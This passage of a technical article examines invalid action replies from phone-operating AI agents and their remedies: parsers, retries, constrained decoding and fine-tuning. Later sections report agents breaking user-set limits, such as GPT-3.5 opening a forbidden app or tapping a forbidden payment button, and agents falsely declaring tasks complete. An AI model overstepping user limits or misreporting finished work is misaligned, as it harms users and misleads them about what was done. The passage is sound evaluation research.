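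At those rates, a budget of 15 steps would leave GPT-4V about 11 actions and Claude 3 Opus about 13. Losing those steps is a real handicap, and Zhang and colleagues call weak format following a significant bottleneck. But the poor results from screenshots must have come largely from the actions the models did take. Both would have had enough usable steps for many of the tasks, and Claude 3 Opus completed no more tasks than GPT-4V even though it left out the action less than half as often.

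It is also unclear how much of the problem came from the models failing to follow instructions. A vision model may describe a screenshot at length before it acts, and a short reply limit would then cut off the action. The rates don't show whether that happened here, but if it did, the remedy would be a higher limit rather than a better model.

### Was the model or the parser at fault?

Checking whether each invalid response identifies exactly one permitted action shows whether a more tolerant parser could have executed the model's choice. Otherwise, the harness would have to guess which action to run.

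GPT-4's blank line is clearly a tolerable kind of error, because the reply had only one reading and ignoring empty lines would have recovered it. The model did break a rule in the prompt, despite being shown two correct exemplars. The 7.5% is therefore a fair score for following that rule exactly, but it is nearly meaningless as a measure of whether GPT-4 could read an article and answer a question about it.

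`ANSWER: salt, pepper and oil` is nearly as easy, because ANSWER is the only action it could mean. SHARE is harder, because interpreting it requires knowing that sharing begins in the "More options" menu, and a harness that did this would be doing part of the agent's job. CLICK(17) on a screen with five elements doesn't indicate which element was intended. A thought with no action doesn't either, unless it names an element that appears only once on the screen.

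Small spelling differences can also determine whether a response counts as invalid. In the AndroidArena paper, the printed prompt offers the action `set-text`, while the sample reply uses `set_text`. The mismatch probably arose in typesetting, but a harness that required an exact match with `set-text` would count `set_text` as an unknown action, in the same category as `READ(4)`.

A parser that accepts loosely formatted responses can also hide errors. DroidBot-GPT's harness acts on the first numbered choice in a sentence, so its invalid rate would be very low, but some of the actions it counted as valid would be wrong taps.

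An invalid rate depends on the model, the prompt and the parser, so a rate reported without the parser's rules is weak evidence about the model alone. The most informative record counts both the replies that match the format exactly and the replies that the harness managed to execute. A large difference between the two counts indicates that the model often departs from the format in ways that don't prevent execution. If both counts are low, the problem goes beyond formatting. Keeping the raw replies lets anyone recount them later with other rules.

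### From LLaMA-2 to LLaMA-3

The June 2024 results repeat the earlier rates for LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5 on the 150 WikiHow tasks and add Meta's next generation of models. LLaMA-3-8B completed 30.67% of the tasks, compared with 20% for LLaMA-2-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

The table of success rates suggests that LLaMA-3-8B improved partly because it formatted its actions better. LLaMA-2-7B never succeeded on a task that ended in a question, whereas LLaMA-3-8B completed 13 of 40. To succeed on such a task, a model must use ANSWER and write the name and brackets correctly, which a model that produced 81% invalid actions couldn't have done often. But LLaMA-3-8B also did much better on tasks within a page, many of which required long scrolling or a search through a menu, and those gains required better choices of action too.

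The two causes can't be separated without invalid response rates for LLaMA-3. The improvement shows that the 2024 rates for LLaMA-2 went out of date within months. Those rates describe one generation of open models and should not be used as an estimate for small models in general.

### Small open models in 2025

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure, the share of operations after which the screen changed, on 138 tasks in nine apps. An operation that changed nothing was presumably useless, whether the harness couldn't perform it or the agent tapped something that doesn't respond. The text agents in the table read compressed markup, started in the right app and had up to 25 steps. "Before" refers to the models as released, and "after" to versions trained on recorded phone use.

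| Model | Screen changed, before | Screen changed, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 52.77% | 92.46% | 2.17% | 23.91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.26% | 92.48% | 4.35% | 19.57% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58.34% | 93.25% | 7.25% | 21.01% |

As released, the three small models wasted between a third and nearly half of their operations. If the count includes replies that the harness rejected, LLaMA-3.1-8B's invalid rate was at most about 47%, and probably lower, because some valid taps also have no effect. The measure can also misclassify operations. The harness waited three seconds after each one, so a slow page might count as unchanged, while a tap on the wrong article would count as effective because it opens a page.

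After the training, the operations of all three small models changed the screen more often than GPT-4's, which did so 86.24% of the time. GPT-4 still completed more tasks, with a success rate of 31.16%.

The measure can be a poor guide to task success. In the same study, the vision model Qwen2-VL-7B, used without fine-tuning and working from screenshots with numbered marks, changed the screen with 84.81% of its operations, close to GPT-4o's 85.36%. However, Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 3.62% of the tasks (5 of 138), while GPT-4o completed 31.16%.

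### Small open models in 2026

The most precise recent count comes from *LLaDA-UI*, the screenshot model trained on computer and phone use. In September 2026, Gu and colleagues reported on every reply an intermediate version gave on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that the harness could parse | 1,824 of 1,849 | 98.65% |
| Replies that also met the rules for actions and arguments | 1,823 of 1,849 | 98.59% |
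| Coordinates within the valid range | 1,457 of 1,457 | 100% |
| Replies with more than one action | 24 of 1,849 | 1.30% |
| Tasks completed | 60 of 116 | 51.72% |

Only 26 replies were invalid, and nearly all the format errors were replies with several actions. The five checks miss this error unless the harness also requires exactly one action per reply. Such replies are ambiguous because the first action may be fine, but the model chose the second without seeing what the first would do.

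The counts also limit how many failures the format can have caused. Even if each of the 26 invalid replies occurred in a different failed run, at least 30 of the 56 failed runs contained only valid replies, and the true number is probably higher. Because the model uses coordinates, this result provides no evidence about replies that name non-existent element IDs.

The recent evidence on general-purpose models without such training is indirect. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) reports that, without extra guidance, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 40.08% of AndroidWorld tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 50.86% and GPT-5.4 completed 56.03%. The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was about seven tenths that of GPT-5.4, a leading proprietary model. On WikiHow in 2024, LLaMA-2-7B's success rate was less than a tenth of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because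 the benchmarks differ, but Qwen3-VL-8B could not have come so close to GPT-5.4 if four out of five of its replies had been invalid.

*MobileWeave* (2026) categorised Qwen3-VL-8B's failures in two runs of the same benchmark. Of 232 task attempts, 122 failed, and all of these were attributed to errors in finding the target, planning, navigating an app or handling a detail of the request. The scheme has no category for invalid responses, so an annotator may have put attempts full of malformed replies under another heading, such as planning. Still, a frequent format problem would have been hard to overlook, so the lack of a category for it suggests that it was no longer prominent.

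The same model also attempted each of AndroidLab's 138 tasks twice and succeeded in 119 of 276 attempts, or 43%. The small open models that Xu and colleagues tested as released completed between 1% and 7%. The prompts and harnesses may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Models trained on phone use have done better at even smaller sizes. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), the roughly 2-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5-2B completed 77 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks under one set of conditions and 78 under another. Completing about two thirds of the tasks both times makes a high rate of invalid responses unlikely. The 8-billion-parameter version that reasons before it acts dropped from 84 completed tasks to 63 between the two conditions, so even a small modern model's score can depend heavily on the set-up around it.

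None of these later tests repeats the early 2024 count on a general-purpose model that reads only text and has no exemplars. Anyone who wants to run such a model on a phone will have to measure its rate of invalid responses with their own prompt and parser. A few hundred varied screens are enough for a useful upper bound. If 300 independent replies contain no invalid response, the true rate is very likely below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing none. The test screens should include some that call for rare actions, such as answering a question or declaring the task finished, because GPT-4 would have passed easily on a sample made up of clicks.

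## Preventing and repairing invalid responses

A builder can deal with invalid responses in four ways, listed here roughly in order of increasing effort. The parser can accept slightly irregular replies, the harness can send back an error message and prompt the model again, the software running the model can block invalid tokens during generation, and the builder can train a model on the format.

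### A more tolerant parser

A parser can safely ignore spaces around an element ID, blank lines before the action and the letter case of the action's name, because they carry no meaning. For example, it can convert `click( 3 )` to `CLICK(3)`. It should not alter the text the agent is about to type, because changing the letter case would make no difference in most search fields but would make a password incorrect.

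A test that didn't involve phones shows how much this can matter. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In the article *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt took one set of their recorded replies, from LLaMA-3-8B, and extracted the answers in three ways.

| Parser | Answers scored as correct |
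|---|---|
| One strict pattern: "answer is" and four letters | 35% |
| Another language model, Claude 3 Haiku | 57% |
| The strict pattern plus four looser ones | 61% |

The replies were the same each time, so the parser alone accounts for the 26-point difference between the two sets of patterns, or about 39 answers out of 150. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E" and "AAA R". Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at the failures, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new replies.

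One of the parser's looser patterns accepts the words "Concatenating them is" followed by four letters. The model writes that sentence while working out its answer, so the parser would take those letters even if the model corrected them on the next line. A phone agent's parser makes the same mistake when it executes an action that the model only mentioned in its thought.

If more than one action fits the reply, the parser has to guess. The harness can match "Tap the search button" to an element if only one is described as "Search", but not if the screen has both a search field and a search button. It is reasonable to repair a reply only if exactly one permitted action fits it, and to require the exact format for anything that deletes, sends or pays. The harness can't always recognise such actions from the action string, since they are often ordinary taps. AutoDroid also checks the screen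 for words such as "warning".

A second model can also repair replies. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to reformat replies that their parser couldn't read, and scores improved in JSON and in YAML, a similar notation. This works for a missing bracket. But the second model can't determine which elements are on the screen from the broken reply alone, and if it also receives the screen, it is in effect choosing the action itself.

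### An error message and another attempt

When a reply has no single meaning, the harness can tell the model what was wrong. After CLICK(17) on WikiHow's home screen, it could add this to the prompt:

```
Element 17 is not on this screen. The elements are 0 to 4.
If the one you need is missing, scroll or go back.
Reply with one action.
```

In theory, retries fix most invalid replies. If 30% of replies are invalid, about the rate for LLaMA-2-70B on WikiHow, and each attempt fails independently, the chance that the first reply and two retries all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Each step would take only 1.39 model calls on average.

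The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same screen and prompt tend to produce the same mistake. If the model always fails on 15% of screens and fails at random on the rest, with the overall first-attempt failure rate still at 30%, two retries reduce failures only to about 15.5%. Retries would not help at all if every failure came from a screen on which the model always fails.

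A low temperature makes a retry more likely to repeat the same invalid response. Suppose the model has written `CLICK(` and gives a probability of 0.60 to the non-existent ID 17, 0.25 to ID 3 and 0.15 to ID 2. At temperature 1 it samples with these probabilities, so three attempts with an unchanged prompt would all produce 17 about 22% of the time. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them to add up to 1. At 0.1, the setting in the WikiHow tests, the probability of ID 17 rises to 99.98%, so all three attempts would almost certainly produce `CLICK(17)`.

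Model services can return different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Rawles and colleagues used that setting for AndroidWorld, and their agent M3A's success still varied when they repeated a task with the same parameters. But a harness can't rely on this variation to fix an invalid reply.

Repeated attempts at whole tasks show a similar pattern. The developers of Midscene, a tool for automating app interfaces, report that it completed 93.10% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on the first attempt, 95.69% within two attempts and 97.41% within three, leaving eight, five and three tasks unfinished. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, fewer than one task would have remained after the second attempt. The failures evidently clustered on particular tasks, and invalid replies may well cluster on particular screens.

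A retry is therefore useful only if something changes, such as the prompt or the temperature. The harness can add an error message that names the fault and lists the valid IDs. It can also raise the temperature for the retry alone. AutoDroid's tests with GPT-3.5 showed that a little more randomness need not make the choices worse. If the prompt quotes the rejected reply, it should clearly label the reply as rejected, since models sometimes copy text from the prompt.

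AutoDroid's executor can't extract the element ID and action from a reply in a non-standard form, so Wen and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank format and, for small models, training. AndroidWorld's M3A agent compares the screens before and after each action. The model then adds a summary to the action history, covering whether the action worked, why it may have failed and what to try next. This procedure deals with actions that ran, but a harness could use the same history to record that a reply was invalid and that no action was taken.

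With GPT-4 Turbo and text input, M3A completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 19.8% for a basic version without the summaries or the advice on using a phone. Part of the gain may come from the advice. On a set of simpler web tasks, the basic version completed 67.7% and M3A 59.7%. Feedback in the history is probably worth including for long tasks, but these figures don't measure how many invalid replies it repairs.

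Each retry adds a model call, which can take half a minute on a phone. The screen may change in that time, so the harness should read it again before acting. Given a list of valid IDs, the model may pick one almost at random, which is why the message above also mentions scrolling and going back. After two failed retries, it is usually better to stop and tell the user than to use up the step budget on the same error.

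### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents the error while the model is writing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software sets the probability of each token that would break the format to zero, a step called masking, and rescales the others to add up to 1, which is renormalising. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule that this block restates in simpler notation:

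```
P_new(token) = P(token) / Z    if the format allows the token
P_new(token) = 0               if it does not

Z = the sum of P over all allowed tokens
```

All these probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the model has written so far.

In the example above, the mask removes ID 17, so *Z* is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The probability of ID 3 rises to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and that of ID 2 rises to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. On WikiHow's home screen, element 2 is the search button and element 3 is the content panel. If the agent needs to search, the outcomes at temperature 1 are as follows.

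| Outcome | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reply, CLICK(17) | 60% | 0% |
| Wrong click, CLICK(3) | 25% | 62.5% |
| Right click, CLICK(2) | 15% | 37.5% |

The mask makes both the right click and the wrong click more likely. At temperature 0.1, the masked model would choose element 3, the wrong one, more than 99% of the time. The harness would have caught CLICK(17) without the mask, and nothing would have happened on the phone, but it can't detect an error when the masked agent taps the wrong element.

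If every ID is a single token, masking gives the same probabilities as retrying with an unchanged prompt until a valid reply appears, but takes only one call. It is therefore faster, but does not improve the model's understanding of the screen.

IDs made of several tokens cause a further problem. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the digit 1 has a probability of 0.60 because it begins 17. The mask allows the 1 because element 1 exists, but then blocks the 7. Only the closing bracket can follow, so the reply becomes CLICK(1). The agent therefore taps the WikiHow logo 60% of the time, although the model gave element 1 on its own almost no probability. The harness can avoid this by using single-token IDs or by scoring every complete ID before choosing one.

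### A grammar for the current screen

The rules for what the model may write form a *grammar*, and the harness can build a new one each time it makes the markup. For the home screen it might look like this:

```
reply     = "CLICK(" id ")" | "INPUT(" id ", " text ")"
          | "SCROLL(" direction ")" | "GOBACK" | "ANSWER(" text ")"
id        = "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4"
direction = "UP" | "DOWN" | "LEFT" | "RIGHT"
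text      = up to 200 characters, without line breaks
```

Only the `id` line changes from screen to screen. With this grammar, the model can't write SHARE, leave out a bracket or name element 17. A reply can still be cut off at the service's length limit, and an ID can become outdated if the screen changes while the model is writing.

Stricter rules can block correct actions. Allowing INPUT only for elements with an `input` tag would block the right action on this WikiHow screen, where the search button is an `img` and the agent starts its search with INPUT(2, do ruby rose hair). Allowing clicks only on elements marked as clickable is equally risky, because Android often puts that flag on a container around the element.

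Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't make a complete correct answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits the answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. Constrained decoding divides the answer's original probability by the *Z* value at each step, and no *Z* can be larger than 1. A grammar that mistakenly excludes the correct answer reduces its probability to zero.

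A model may name a non-existent element because the one it needs isn't on the screen. A grammar that offered only clicks would force it to tap something anyway, so the grammar needs actions other than clicks. SCROLL and GOBACK help, and the builder could add an action for reporting that nothing suitable is visible.

The builder also needs control over the model's token probabilities, which is simple with an open model. With a cloud service, the harness can use only the kinds of constraint the service offers. Checking tokens takes some time, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2025 benchmark JSONSchemaBench as finding that this overhead grows with the constraint's complexity. A list of IDs and five action names is very simple compared with most JSON schemas.

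### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

Guaranteeing valid replies may not be worthwhile if it makes the model reason less well, and Tam and colleagues found signs in 2024 that it can. They compared free text with instructions to use a format and with JSON mode, a service setting that makes the model return JSON. On three reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally produced lower scores. In the last-letter task, LLaMA-3-8B scored about 38 points lower with JSON than with free text. Only 0.15% of its JSON replies failed to parse, so broken syntax can't explain the drop.

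The order of the fields explains some of the results. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to the last-letter task put the answer before the reason, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Tam and colleagues also tried a newer OpenAI setting that enforces a complete schema. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 91.71% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.57% in free text. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.07%, compared with 83.11% in free text.

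Kurt's main objection is that the prompts weren't equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. He wrote a better prompt with a worked example, and LLaMA-3-8B then answered 77% of the last-letter questions correctly with the constraint and 73% without it. The difference of about six questions could be chance, and Kurt was writing for .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding. His point about the prompts still holds, because a comparison that changes both the prompt and the decoding can't show which one lowered accuracy.

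Later tests separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models and four commercial API models. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format, before any masking. Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and constrained only the final answer to the last-letter task, which had to be exactly four letters. With plain-text answers, all six Qwen models they tested this way improved by 2.8 to 5.8 points. In their other tests, ruling out impossible answers helped more consistently than enforcing a format's punctuation. A list of valid element IDs is the more useful kind of constraint because it rules out impossible answers.

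Weaker models still perform worse when they have to follow an output format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whatever the format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points when it had to reason and write JSON at once. Strong models can also lose accuracy with JSON. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of errors in tool use, found that structured output also lowered performance when models had to write function calls, and suggests that the extra spaces, colons and indentation are the cause. An action string such as CLICK(3) needs very little of this extra formatting.

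None of these results comes from a phone agent, and choosing a button is more like picking an answer from a list than solving a mathematics problem. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often matched or beat free text on tasks that involve picking from a list. For example, it considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance at choosing among 49 diseases. Deciding whether a task is finished takes some reasoning, so a constraint that leaves no room for reasoning could make that decision less reliable.

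A builder can largely avoid the dispute by letting the model write its thought freely and constraining only the action that follows. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the model reasons in ordinary text until it produces the token that would normally end the reply. The software then constrains the output while the model writes its final answer. The method added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

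Constraining the thought itself has less predictable effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on two sets of mathematics problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder set by 6.6%.

### Training on the format

Training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the model instead of the software around it. The builder collects many screens, each paired with the right action string, and adjusts the model's weights to make those strings more probable. The model learns the format and may also learn to choose better actions. On WikiHow, AgentTuning, the method behind AgentLM, improved the model's formatting far more than its choice of actions.

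To create AndroidLab's training data, annotators carried out tasks on phones while a tool recorded each screen and action. A second annotator and a scoring model then checked the recordings. Xu and colleagues trained six open models on 726 of these recordings, with 6,208 steps in total. The average success rate rose by about 17 percentage points for the three text models and from 1.93% to 13.28% for the three vision models.

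The vision models improved for different reasons.

| Model | Screen changed, before | Screen changed, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 | 17.97% | 85.58% | 1 of 138 | 16 of 138 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.81% | 88.29% | 5 of 138 | 25 of 138 |

Before training, more than four fifths of CogVLM2's operations had no effect on the screen, so it had to learn to produce usable actions. Most of Qwen2-VL-7B's operations already had an effect. Training raised its success rate fivefold, mainly because it learned to choose better operations, which a parser or grammar could not have achieved.

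For five of the six models, Xu and colleagues trained the base version, which had only learned to continue text, but took the "before" figures from the version already tuned to follow instructions, because base models can't follow a prompt reliably. The gains are too large for this difference to explain them all, but they don't measure the effect of the recordings alone.

Trained models also wrote shorter replies, averaging about five tokens, compared with 68 for untrained models that wrote a thought first. Short replies save time on a phone but leave no room for reasoning, which can help untrained models. For example, GPT-4o's success rate on AndroidLab rose from 25.36% to 33.33% when it wrote a thought before each action.

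AutoDroid needs far less human work. It turns the record of its own exploration into training examples, and Wen and colleagues added a few human-made examples from other apps. Training Vicuna-7B on these examples took about four GPU hours. It raised the model's share of correct actions from 11.3% to 57.7% and its completion rate from 0.6% to 41.1%.

In both projects, the training data came largely from the apps in the test. The results show that a small model can learn to operate particular apps, which is useful for automating them, but they provide little evidence of how the model would perform on an app it has never seen. The agent is also no longer zero-shot. If the builder adds an action or changes the markup, the model may need new training examples, whereas a prompted model needs only a new line in its instructions.

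### Small models built for phone actions

Some designs go further and don't write most actions as text at all. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Neural App Control*, built LiMAC around a network with 520 million parameters that works in stages:

1. It turns the task and each element on the screen into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
2. It chooses one of eleven action types, such as click, scroll or type.
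3. For a click, it compares a vector for the intended action with the vector of each element and selects the most similar one.
4. If the action needs text, a small vision-language model writes it. The software supplies the beginning of the reply, up to the point where the text goes, so that this model can't change the action.

The network chooses among eleven action types, so it can't output an unknown one, and it selects click targets from existing elements. The vision-language model writes text for fewer than 15% of actions, so it has few opportunities to produce a malformed reply.

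Christianos and colleagues trained LiMAC on about 13,000 recordings from AndroidControl and tested it on other recordings from the same collection. They measured accuracy as the share of steps on which the agent's action matched the recorded one.

| Agent | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text only | 4.87 s | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 10.64 s | 57.5% |
| Florence2, a small trained vision model | 0.50 s | 57.0% |
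| LiMAC with Florence2 for the text | 0.34 s | 63.1% |
| LiMAC for the action type, GPT-4o for the rest | 7.57 s | 67.4% |

The last row shows that GPT-4o was still better at finding the right element to click. When the action was already known to be a click, GPT-4o found the right element 77.1% of the time and LiMAC 65.4%. LiMAC always selects a real element, but in about a third of these cases it was the wrong one. LiMAC was better at choosing the type of action, which it got right 82.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o with screenshots.

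LiMAC relies on images of the elements as well as text, and its accuracy falls to 56.0% without the images. Its list of action types is fixed, so a new type would require more training. The test used recorded screens, so it doesn't show how many tasks LiMAC could complete on a live phone. Christianos and colleagues name recovery from errors as future work.

*AutoDroid-V2* (2024) reduces the number of replies needed from the model. A small model, trained with automatically written documentation for each app, writes one script for several steps. This uses fewer tokens and takes less time than requesting each action separately, but the script has to cover screens that the model hasn't been shown yet.

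### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which check the replies fail, so the builder should begin by sorting a sample of raw replies by type.

| Invalid response | First step | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra line breaks or spaces, wrong letter case, a colon for brackets | Accept it in the parser and log it | Correct the sample reply in the prompt |
| A thought that stops before the action | Check whether the reply reached the length limit, and raise it | Ask again for the action alone |
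| Prose with no action | Retry with the list of actions | Constrain the line after the thought |
| Several actions in one reply | Retry and ask for one | Use a grammar that ends after one action |
| An unknown action, such as SHARE | Retry with the list, and check whether it lacks something the task needs | Constrain the action names |
| A non-existent element | Check for a stale ID or an element missing from the markup, then retry with the valid IDs | Constrain the IDs, with a way to scroll or go back |

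With a small open model that makes many kinds of error, it makes sense to skip retries and start with constrained decoding, which adds little overhead once the model runs on the builder's own hardware. Training is worth the effort if the agent will use the same few apps for a long time, or if its replies are valid but it still chooses poor actions.

After each change, the builder should compare completed tasks and wrong taps as well as the invalid rate. A grammar immediately brings that rate close to zero, even if it turns every invalid CLICK(17) into a tap on the wrong element. If a wrong tap could delete a message or place an order, the harness should ask the user instead of repairing the invalid reply.

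## Errors that remain when every reply is valid

A harness can reject CLICK(17) on a screen with five elements before anything happens on the phone, but it carries out a valid tap on the wrong element. The harm depends on what that element does. A tap on the back button closes the wrong article, and a switch is easy to flip back if someone notices. But a user can't take back a final payment or, in many apps, a sent message.

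Benchmarks measure little of this harm. DailyDroid has no tasks with payments or other irreversible actions. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does include purchases and bookings among its 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps. Each task lists things the agent must not do, such as completing a payment that the user only asked to preview, and a person watches every run and can stop it. Even so, an unwanted payment would lower the success rate by the same amount as an unfinished search.

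### Loops, false endings and broken limits

An agent can keep sending valid actions without making progress, for instance by re-entering search terms that returned nothing useful. Xing and colleagues counted repeated and cyclical actions in AndroidArena. LLaMA-2 had a high rate of them, and GPT-4 also tended to repeat wrong actions in several apps.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report more recent counts in *Trace2World*. They rebuilt 50 real apps as practice environments, using recordings of people using the apps. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open general-purpose model, in 40 of these environments and tested it on 1,044 other tasks, with three attempts at each.

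| Share of attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 40.9% | 61.1% |
| Agent stuck in a loop | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Agent wrongly declared the task complete | 12.7% | 10.2% |

Training roughly halved the loops but removed only about a fifth of the false completions. False completions are often worse for the user. When an agent loops until it runs out of steps, the user can see that it failed, but a user who is told that a message was sent has no reason to check.

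The trained model reached the step limit in about half of its failed runs (613). In 511 of these, the agent had made no new progress in its last ten actions. When Wang and colleagues allowed 15 more actions, only 18 runs succeeded.

*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* recommends a higher step limit for reasoning models. In its DailyDroid tests, o4-mini often used up steps by noticing a mistake and going back, and ten of its runs hit the limit. This seems to conflict with the Trace2World results, but DailyDroid allowed only ten steps, while Trace2World allowed 30 to 60. A limit of ten probably cuts off some agents that are still making progress, whereas an agent still going after 30 or more steps is usually stuck.

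Agents also break limits the user has set. AndroidArena has 35 tasks with a restriction on an app, a page or a single element.

| Restriction | Example | GPT-3.5 violations | GPT-4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Don't use the Weather app | 20.7% | 0% |
| Page | Don't open the list of labels in Gmail | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Element | Don't tap the payment button | 33% | 0% |

When asked to find the forecast without using the Weather app, GPT-3.5 opened it anyway, while GPT-4 searched in a browser. The 35 tasks were spread over three kinds of restriction, so one or two runs could change the violation rates noticeably, and GPT-4's rates of zero don't show that it would always obey.

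A harness can enforce app and button restrictions without relying on the model. It can block a forbidden app from opening, and it can reject a forbidden button's ID or leave the button out of the markup. Page restrictions are harder to enforce because the harness often can't determine where a tap leads until the new page opens. GPT-4 still broke some page restrictions, perhaps because a button's label doesn't always show which page it opens.

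### What failed runs have in common

The DailyDroid study sorted all 209 failures in its 300 runs by cause. The table combines results from GPT-4o and o4-mini, with 150 runs for each type of input.

| Cause of failure | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| The harness couldn't retrieve the whole screen | 52 | 52 |
| A needed element was missing from the markup | 13 | 13 |
| The app's design was confusing | 5 | 5 |
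| The harness couldn't perform the right action | 12 | 8 |
| The model understood the screen but chose wrongly | 17 | 10 |
| The model misjudged a step or whether the task was finished | 4 | 3 |
| The agent reached the step limit | 3 | 8 |
| The task was impossible or ambiguous | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 108 | 101 |

Half of all failures began with a screen that the harness couldn't retrieve properly. Screenshots didn't reduce that number, because the agent still had no element to select. Only 27 of the 209 failures were plain wrong choices. This probably underestimates how often these models choose badly, since examiners stopped hopeless runs after four or five steps, before the model could make later mistakes. One researcher assigned the categories, so some of the boundaries may be a matter of judgment.

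In 20 failures, the harness couldn't perform the right action. The phone supports a long press, for example, but the harness's action list didn't include one. The invented action SHARE in the WikiHow tests was roughly the opposite problem.

A run can fail even when every tap is valid. To set a 25-minute timer, the agent has to enter 2 and then 5, but the models kept choosing 5 first. Both digits were on the screen, so either tap would have worked. The study classes this error as a case of confusing design, because the way digits fill the timer's display also confuses people.

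*MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) divides failures on AndroidWorld into six categories. Its agent works from screenshots and uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision model.

- Planning: the action is wrong or insufficient, or the agent stops too early.
- Navigation: the agent can't find an element or function.
- Interaction: the agent finds the element but can't operate it.
- Perception: the agent misreads text or misunderstands an icon.
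- Grounding: the agent describes the right target but gives the wrong coordinates.
- Other: for example, a wrong final answer.

The agent failed 59 of the 116 tasks without its error-checking parts and 45 with them. With them, it had fewer failures in most categories, especially perception and navigation. The shares in each category can't be compared with DailyDroid's, because the two schemes classify failures differently. For example, a search bar missing from the markup would count as a harness fault in one and probably as a navigation failure in the other.

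### Which recovery methods help

One way to help an agent recover from errors is to let the model learn from a failed run. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next run. Xing and colleagues used Reflexion for up to five rounds on tasks that involve two apps. Success rates rose, but rerunning the failed tasks without notes worked just as well, so the benefit apparently came from the extra attempts.

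There were only 22 such tasks, so the test could have missed a small benefit. Still, Xing and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A failed run full of repeated taps contains little information about what would have worked, and an app offers far more possible actions than the simple settings where Reflexion had done well.

Their second, much simpler idea was to add a sentence to the prompt at each step, giving the number of times the agent had already visited the current screen and taken a given action there. On the Camera app, this raised GPT-4's success rate by up to 27%. As the step limit rose from 5 to 45, the agent without the counts repeated itself more, while the agent with them kept exploring. Xing and colleagues chose Camera because GPT-4 repeated itself most there, so the gain would probably be smaller in other apps. But the counts need no extra model call, so they are worth trying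 in any harness that can recognise when two screens are the same.

A harness can also take failed choices away from the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2 on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks such as choosing from a menu. There were no exemplars. The method works as follows:

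1. The harness detects that the attempt has failed, for example because a screen has repeated or hasn't changed.
2. The model names the earliest wrong action and suggests a replacement.
3. In the next attempt, the harness repeats the steps before that point and then carries out the replacement.
4. If the replacement fails too, the harness removes the IDs of the failed elements from the markup for that step. Their text remains, so the model can still read them but has no number with which to select them.

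When Li and colleagues' agent corrected failed steps and tried again, its success rate on 11 of the harder tasks rose from 73.5% on the first attempt to 87.3% within five attempts. Repeating the tasks unchanged would probably have helped much less, since the model ran at a temperature of 0. The method prevents repeated clicks but not repeated typing. In rare cases, the agent still alternated between two failed sequences because correcting an early step erased the record of later ones.

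Both Reflexion and this method restart the task. On a test platform the restart is clean, but on someone's own phone the second attempt begins with whatever the first one left behind, such as a half-written message or an extra calendar entry.

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks each action during the run. Rules first test whether the action was valid and whether the screen changed. A trained model then compares the screens before and after and judges whether the action helped. If either check fails, another trained model proposes a different action from the previous screen.

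| Checks in use | Task success on Mobile3M |
|---|---|
| None | 48.46% |
| Rules only | 48.79% |
| Trained judge only | 53.66% |
| Both | 54.11% |

The rules added less than half a point because the agent rarely produced invalid actions. Almost all of the gain came from judging valid actions, but the breakdown of all actions shows that the judge was far from reliable.

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted |
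|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8.48% | 10.98% |
| Right actions | 2.81% | 77.73% |

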